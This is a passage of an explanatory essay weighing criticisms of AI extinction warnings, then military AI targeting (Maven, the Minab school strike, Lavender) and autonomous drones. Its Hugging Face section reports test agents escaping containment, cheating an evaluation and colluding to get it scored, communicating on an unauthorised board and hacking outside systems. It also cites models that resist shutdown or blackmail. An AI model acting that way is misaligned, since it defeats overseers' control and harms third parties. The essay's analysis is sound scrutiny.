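Few people can check a forecast of human extinction, so many judge it by who makes it. Critics accuse the people who warn about AI of exaggerating for money, describing machines in misleading language, arguing carelessly and drawing attention away from the harm AI does now. Any of these charges could be fair even if the warnings are true.

### Commercial motive

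A company might profit from calling its own product dangerous. A system that could threaten humanity would have to be very powerful, and that power attracts investors. Frightened governments might also pass rules that are too expensive for a large company's small rivals to follow.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a version of this charge about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. It notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. This is good evidence that companies have financial reasons to promise powerful AI. It is weaker evidence that they have financial reasons to warn of danger, because such warnings don't reassure investors who already believe in the profits. But if companies exaggerate how soon AI will outperform people, they also make the danger look closer than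 it is. That is a reason to rely more on outside measurements, such as METR's, than on company forecasts.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had attracted investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that growth more simply and may also explain why the warnings spread. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the harm from their products. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If that is true, OpenAI didn't expect fear to help its business.

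A Californian bill on catastrophic risk also counts against the idea that warnings protect large companies. It focused on the largest AI models, so it would have burdened the leading companies most, though other rules might favour them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought it would burden the state's AI companies and overlook smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

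Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is a useful test because its readers are deciding whether to invest. Reporters saw a draft in September 2026, and Anthropic filed the public version in late October. In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Risks fill 93 pages, about 28% of the filing, compared with 80 of 261 pages, or 31%, in the draft (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave risks about 14% of its prospectus, going by the page counts in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

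The page count is weak evidence, because companies that sell shares have to disclose their risks, and Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Lawyers have good reason to include anything that shareholders might later sue over. Anthropic's statement that AI "could" pose existential risks also doesn't commit it to any probability, so the filing adds no support for Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%.

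Anthropic's warnings may have discouraged some investors, even if the company meant to impress them. Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had "every reason to question" whether Anthropic could keep expanding when its models misbehave. However, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. Those dangers are therefore part of its case for investing.

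In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". In thezvi's reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary business problem.

A company's actions are a better guide to its beliefs than what it writes for investors. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in the draft, but had said earlier in September that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. thezvi finds that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A critic could fairly conclude that Anthropic doesn't fully believe its warnings, or that it does but thinks competition leaves it no choice.

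Other warnings have come from people and companies that gave something up. In late September OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company wouldn't go ahead with its own share sale while safety risks were growing, according to the Los Angeles Times. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely, and Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Many people who warn about AI, including the academics, politicians and philanthropists who signed the 2023 statement, have no AI company to promote, though academics can benefit when their subject seems important.

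A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Tobacco companies had a motive to deny that smoking kills, but we know that it does because researchers studied smokers. Someone who gives up a good job to warn the world is probably sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. Sceptics can have motives too. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, which develops AI, when he dismissed speculative predictions about AI in 2024. Motives matter most when nobody outside a company can check its claims, which is often true of tests on unreleased models.

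### "Rogue" and "escape"

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that phrases such as "going rogue" and "escape" are convenient for AI companies, because people who think AI agents act on their own are less likely to blame the companies that built them. Heidy Khlaaf makes the same charge about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the attack. She thinks describing the models as autonomous lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products sound extremely powerful.

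According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. They broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test, and that they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheating. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message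 board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

Much of the evidence supports Khlaaf. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and its attempt to isolate them failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI's automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. So OpenAI already had precautions that would probably have helped, but apparently didn't use them in the test.

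Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. Suppose a model misbehaved in one test run in ten and the precautions cut this to one in a thousand. A company that ran a million similar tasks a day would still have a thousand cases of misbehavior daily.

OpenAI's carelessness explains how its agents got out, but not why they attacked another company when nobody had told them to. Even if OpenAI is to blame for the escape, other companies still need to know that such agents may attack them. Anthropic and Meta said afterwards that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. All of these companies may have been careless in similar ways, but the number of cases makes it harder to blame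 only one company's mistakes.

There is no sign that the agents wanted to do damage for its own sake. OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were looking for answers to the test, but at least one was able to recognise the attack for what it was. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes an agent that called another's activity malicious and took no part. The others may not have had the same information, but Fortune (2026) went too far in concluding from the agents' motives that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

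"Escape" is a misleading word for what happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents reached the internet, but their parameters never left OpenAI's computers. OpenAI should therefore still have been able to switch them off. The foundation still calls the incident an early case of AI going "rogue", because the agents got into Hugging Face's systems without any person's knowledge or approval. "Rogue" is accurate in that sense, but misleading if it suggests a rebellion.

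Some accounts were much more extravagant. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three successive "AI civilisations", including self-sacrifice and rebirth. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised this way of describing software and thought OpenAI had encouraged it. The underlying event, in which 1,200 copies of a program cheated on a test together, is worrying even when described plainly.

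This language didn't spare OpenAI blame, if that was the intent. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI mentions both the reduced safeguards and the models' "misaligned" actions in its account, so it doesn't blame only the models.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI or from investigators who depended on it for access. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" OpenAI had set for the investigators. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

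### The quality of the research

Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, doubts that computer scientists are the right people to predict what AI will do to society. He told Georgia Tech that computer scientists are "overwhelmed by its success" but not very good at placing AI in a social and historical context. In a paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy, he argues that society shapes how far AI can go, and he found no agreement on what AGI means.

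Mueller's objection applies to some parts of the extinction argument more than others. Computer scientists are well placed to study whether training can give a system goals that nobody intended. They have no special knowledge of whether companies would deploy such a system anyway, or whether governments could contain it. But anyone who predicts that society will keep control of AI also needs computer scientists' expertise, because that prediction depends on assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

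In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature. They searched two databases of scholarly publications in September 2024 and found 188 items after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts, and 81 peer-reviewed papers after reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. The team found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" about existential risk and little discussion of politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies.

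Many of the papers define dangerous AI by its inner experience. One says the turning point comes when AI acquires "self-consciousness", and another predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". These are a poor basis for a forecast, since nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has either kind of awareness. But Carlsmith's argument is about planning and power, and does not depend on AI having inner experience.

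Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected them to be better argued than the rest, which makes the result more embarrassing for the field. But this choice excluded books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the blogs and commentaries where much of the debate takes place. The search relied on phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", so it could easily have missed experiments on the goals that AI systems learn. The review is good evidence that much of the academic writing on the subject is weak, but it doesn't test the best arguments for worrying, many of which appeared elsewhere.

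### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the journal's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called it very unlikely that superintelligent systems would destroy humanity, and said that concentrating on this "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

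This objection holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, and Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it does. Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes in the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as the extinction warnings spread, judging by internet searches and the funding of organisations that work on it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since a measure that reduces bias in today's models may do nothing about the risk of extinction.

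The warnings have influenced politicians. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. Her speech shows that the warnings reached her, but not that they led her to neglect anything else.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea directly in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the risks. The table shows how the headlines about existential threat changed the ratings.

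| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment, 2024 | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a result that wasn't statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and chance alone would make about three of them look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

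The only result in the table that suggests distraction is the 0.42-point fall in how serious people thought the immediate harms would be. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. People also consistently thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones, whatever they had read.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about deepfakes or job losses, at least in the short term. But the critics worry mainly about limited space and money. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may leave out one about biased software, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence has less to spend on privacy. An experiment in which researchers choose the headlines can't measure either effect.

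Warnings about extinction may not be a very effective way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health, worry people more. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

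### Whether correcting human failings would be enough

Swoboda and colleagues describe a related argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. Its proponents accept that AI could be an existential danger, but only because people are careless, greedy or bad at regulating it. They conclude that people need not spend much on studying AI takeovers, because there are already good reasons to correct those failings. The argument resembles Hiltzik's view that we should worry about people and not machines.

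They agree that better human conduct would reduce many of the risks but doubt it would be enough. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender could call that a human failing too, since somebody should have checked, but if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to correct. People may also be unable to overcome their limitations in time. Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of these leading experts must be badly wrong, and humanity may get only one chance to deal with a hostile superintelligence.

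The Hugging Face attack illustrates both sides of this argument. OpenAI reduced its safeguards and responded slowly. Those were human failings, and ordinary good engineering might well have stopped the agents. But OpenAI had to study how its models behaved with and without ChatGPT's usual software and instructions to learn how much difference these made. Correcting the human mistakes also requires that kind of research into the models.

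## AI that selects targets in war

Armies already use AI to help decide what to attack. These decision-support systems sort information and recommend actions while a person formally decides, unlike autonomous weapons, which attack without further approval. Even when decision-support software works as intended, it can help an army kill the wrong people.

Michael Hiltzik blamed AI for selecting the primary school in Minab, southern Iran, that American missiles hit on 28 February 2026. Reporters and United Nations (UN) investigators have worked out much of what went wrong, and their accounts only partly support his claim.

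### From raw data to a strike

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to 2017, when the Pentagon began using image recognition to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Maven has since grown into a tool for planning whole campaigns, and a target now passes through roughly five stages:

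1. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists possible targets, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and ranks them by strategic importance.
3. It suggests which unit should attack, with which weapon and from which direction.
4. People review the target and a commander approves it. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers have traditionally taken part.
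5. A crew carries out the strike. Maven can then go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and Klare describes commanders using the combined system to produce and rank lists of targets. Military Times adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed in Iran. Military Times, relaying The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither figure shows how many of those sites planners would have chosen anyway. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and turned to OpenAI and other companies.

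Maven's main attraction is speed. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes. That comparison comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report based partly on interviews with officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. In March the Pentagon ordered all branches of the military to adopt Maven by September.

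### The strike on Minab

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. In the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, people in contact with families in Minab say staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son, drove towards a supermarket and heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

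Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the compound as a whole, which the school shared with a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) attributes the lowest count to Minab's prosecutor. Iranian state media soon settled on 168. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) gave at least 175 in April, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported Iranian claims of up to 180, along with doubts about them. The best-supported estimate, from the London conflict-tracking group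 Airwars, is between 157 and 168. Airwars confirmed the names of 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. At the time of the early counts, Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." But Shalev notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the attack, conceded in May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

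In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It isn't a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that the United States acted recklessly by not checking what the building was. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026). The finding doesn't depend on whether AI was involved, since an army has the same duty to verify a target whether a person or a program suggested it.

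### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building had once belonged to the naval base. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website. American intelligence records still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and planners entered it into Maven under that description.

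At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database the military uses to choose targets. The Decoder, drawing on an earlier Los Angeles Times report, reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its record.

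Other checks might have caught the mistake. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, but Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. Cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then stopped the office from updating it. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a proposed strike. It is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

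Hegseth had also cut roughly 90% of the staff on several teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, leaving fewer than 20 people, according to the Los Angeles Times. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because so few were left and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews weren't compulsory but had become routine. The officials who described the inquiry couldn't say whether a review would have saved the school.

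According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission says the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources, however, say the building was chosen because of its old classification. Both could be true, since a report that a commander was inside would seem more believable to someone who thought the building was military. But they are different errors, and software that checked the age of a building's record would not necessarily catch a false report about a person.

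### Human error or too much trust in Maven

Many military people blame human error. Officials told The New York Times in March that the mistake was "human error in wartime" and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Former military officials told Semafor much the same. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that the missile had "almost definitely" gone to the coordinates it was given, though he had no inside knowledge. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

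The facts about the database support this view. Before the war, people classified the building, failed to connect the systems and left the record uncorrected. Such errors can happen without advanced AI. Some of the target data the United States used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, and in August 2021 American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed 10 civilians in a drone strike.

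But officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected it to flag old information or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. It's not clear why they expected this. If they thought the software had already checked a record, they had less reason to check it themselves. So even if Maven did exactly what Palantir had promised, its presence could still have made the strike more likely.

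This problem is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, fears approval could become "a mere formality". Bloomberg's sources describe a slightly different problem, in which the staff seem to have trusted Maven to perform a check it wasn't performing. Training could correct that misunderstanding more easily than a general habit of deferring to computers.

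The later account deserves more weight than the reassurances given in March, which came within weeks of the strike and before investigators had finished. But neither is strong evidence. The officials are anonymous, and someone in Central Command might prefer to blame a software company or a cabinet secretary. Palantir has an interest in denying fault.

The effect of speed is harder to assess. The officials blame the compressed planning on the government's demand for an overwhelming attack, which was a human decision. Commanders seem to have used Maven's speed to attack more places, though a defender of Maven could argue that quicker lists leave more time for checking. Airwars found that the campaign hit more sites in its opening days than other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza. Only the government's planning records could show whether it would have ordered so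 many strikes without Maven.

Hiltzik's version is therefore too strong. People had labelled the building a military site long before the war, so AI did not discover it and mistake it for a base. The evidence does suggest that AI helped turn that old mistake into a strike, by moving the site quickly through the process and perhaps by making people less careful. But it can't show that the school would have survived without Maven, because the rushed schedule, the missing specialists, the old database and the new software all affected the strike, and their effects can't be separated.

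The Pentagon's report might narrow this down if it shows who opened the record, how long they looked at it and what they thought Maven had checked. Investigators had nearly finished months before September, but in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had apparently still not released it in early December. Both houses of Congress have considered legislation to force its release. The Times of Israel's *Trump denies reported plan to sack ‘bad ass’ Hegseth as defense secretary* notes that Democrats will be able to open their own investigations when they take control in January.

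### How speed multiplies mistakes

The number of targets per reviewer matters because it limits how long each review can take. As a hypothetical example, suppose planners prepare 1,000 targets and 2% of them, or 20 sites, are wrong because their records are out of date. If the reviewers have 500 working hours between them, they can spend half an hour on each target. With a tenth of the staff, they have three minutes. If a half-hour review catches 80% of the outdated records, four wrong sites remain on the list, but if a three-minute review catches only 30%, 14 remain.

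Nobody has published the real rates for Iran. The example also leaves out software that might help reviewers work faster, perhaps cutting a thirty-minute review to three minutes.

Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different evidence. Three reviewers who each independently catch half of the outdated records would together miss two or three of the 20. If all three consult the same database, they may all approve the same wrong sites, however carefully they work. This could explain why several reviews failed to correct the Minab record. Checking the school's website would have helped more than rechecking the old entry.

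Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) argues that the military should not base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations, and asks Congress to find out how the military uses them. The military could easily meet that rule formally by having a person approve each target after three minutes, but that person may have no independent reason to think the decision is right.

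### Lavender in Gaza

Journalists quickly labelled the attack on Iran the "first AI war", which *AI, international law, and the Minab test* calls misleading. Israel had already used AI to select targets in Gaza. +972 Magazine and Local Call published the best-known account, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, in April 2024. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

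Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. By their account, the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results by hand and knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said the army had at times allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli army denied this, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

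If the officers' figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, or 10 percent of the 37,000 on its list. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check the whole list in only about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths. The figures come from anonymous officers describing a secret system, and outsiders can't check them.

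If the officers' description is accurate, Lavender is a clearer case of AI choosing targets than Minab. Anyone who looks at a recent photograph can usually tell whether a building is a school. Membership of an armed group is much harder to confirm, especially in 20 seconds, so a reviewer has little basis for overruling the machine's score. But people set the limit on civilian deaths, and an army that accepts 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant will kill many civilians even if everyone on its list is a militant.

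### Whether AI makes targeting more precise

Supporters of these systems say they help commanders make better decisions as well as faster ones. Admiral Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" of huge amounts of data. The claim is plausible, but a precise strike can still hit the wrong target if the record of what a building is used for is wrong. This can happen even when an image-recognition program correctly labels the objects in an image and the missile lands exactly where it was aimed, as the one at Minab seems to have done.

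Published figures suggest that military image recognition is unreliable. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times relays. In 2021, an experimental Air Force program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. The general who described the test attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

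These results are several years old, and Maven may have improved since. They are also poor evidence about Minab, where the building was large and fixed, so finding it didn't require a computer. Matviyuk says that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets on the Ukrainian front because soldiers camouflage them, but he thinks it works well against targets in the open. Iran's fixed bases are more like targets in the open. With such sites, it is harder to know what people use them for now.

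AI might be good at that task because it could search many more sources than an analyst has time for and connect records in separate systems. Some targeting experts want software to compare each proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, according to The Decoder. After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence for reasons to reject a target. One unnamed person familiar with the matter said the tools had already caught some anomalies.

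The case for automatic checks is stronger because careful human checking was already in decline. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely fill the posts in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. An automatic check might help the few remaining specialists decide where to look, though it would not replace the missing ones.

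Suppose such a tool flags 90% of outdated records and mistakenly flags 10% of sound ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets with 20 outdated records, it would flag 18 outdated records and 98 sound ones. Reviewers would have 116 targets to examine closely instead of 1,000, but the tool would miss two outdated records. This would be an improvement, provided reviewers didn't grow tired of false alarms or assume that the other 884 records were all sound.

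An army can lower its error rate and still make more mistakes if it attacks more targets. If it attacks 200 targets and 2% of them are wrong, it hits four wrong sites. If better software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets, it hits ten wrong sites. A faster campaign may save lives in some wars by ending them sooner, but the war with Iran was still going on in December.

Deciding between these possibilities would require data on whole campaigns. The White House claimed in April that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, but that is false if one of them was a primary school. More useful data would include how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each, and how many civilians died per strike and in total, before and after the army adopted the software. Even then, a fall in deaths per strike might have nothing to do with AI, because wars differ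 in so many other ways.

A controlled test would be more informative. An army could add known schools and clinics, with deliberately outdated records, to a practice target list. Two groups of experienced officers would then review the list in the same amount of time, one with Maven and one without. If the Maven group removed more of these sites, the result would support the claim about precision. If it removed fewer because the officers assumed that the software had already checked, the result would be direct evidence of the misplaced trust that Bloomberg's sources described. The army could repeat the test with less time per target to measure the effect of speed separately, and could publish the results without revealing any real target.

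## Weapons that choose and attack their own targets

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its own targets, whereas with the Maven targeting software a person still decides whether to attack, at least formally. Most of the AI drones in Ukraine in 2026 still attack what a pilot has chosen, although people often call any drone with AI on board a killer robot.

### How much a drone does for itself

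The levels of autonomy differ in who chooses the target and who steers the drone in the last stretch of its flight.

| Level | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The pilot | The pilot |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot | Software on the drone |
| Full target selection | Software, within limits that people set beforehand | Software on the drone |

Many attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of an FPV drone with terminal guidance, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose computer can take over for the last 500 metres. The pilot flew it towards an old car and selected the car. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and it flew to the car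 by itself.

With full target selection, people still decide where to send the drone and what sort of thing it should attack, but software picks the individual object. The Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov told Gwara Media that an AI-driven drone can follow an instruction to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it detects. Such an instruction would apply to a warehouse full of food as well as one full of shells. Russian forces used AI-driven V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

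Accounts of Ukraine's Hornet drone differ. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a general area more than 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto the military targets they find. But in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment describes a Hornet that stays in touch with its operator by satellite and locks onto a target. Both could be right if the software finds targets and the operator confirms them while the link works. Neither account makes clear whether a Hornet ever attacks a target that no person has approved.

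A report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, concluded that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. There now seem to be exceptions. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that the creators of some systems acknowledge their weapons can already attack soldiers without human input. Terminal guidance is still far more common.

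### How much terminal guidance helps

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian forces then often need only one or two drones per target, instead of eight or nine. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. If a hypothetical $500 drone without the module hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 75% lowers the cost per hit to $800.

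The hit rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled comparison. CSIS notes that precision isn't very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", so some of these successes may be near misses. Manufacturers often can't check whether a strike succeeded. In a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, the chief operating officer of NORDA Dynamics said his company couldn't always confirm strikes because of jamming around valuable targets. The company had delivered more than 10,000 units of its targeting software, and he was certain of three destroyed tanks. A large improvement is still believable, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot just before impact will usually miss.

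In 2024 Ukraine's armed forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of about two million produced, or one in 200. The share has probably grown since. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis alone.

### Why armies want autonomy and where it fails

Jamming is the main reason for the switch. A jammer drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, but this doesn't stop a drone that no longer needs those signals. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said that without AI guidance he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Some drones also navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored maps.

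Autonomy could also let a small army use more weapons. An interceptor pilot now handles one engagement at a time, but DroneXL (2026) reports that manufacturers want one pilot to oversee several. One manufacturer, SkyFall, is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack.

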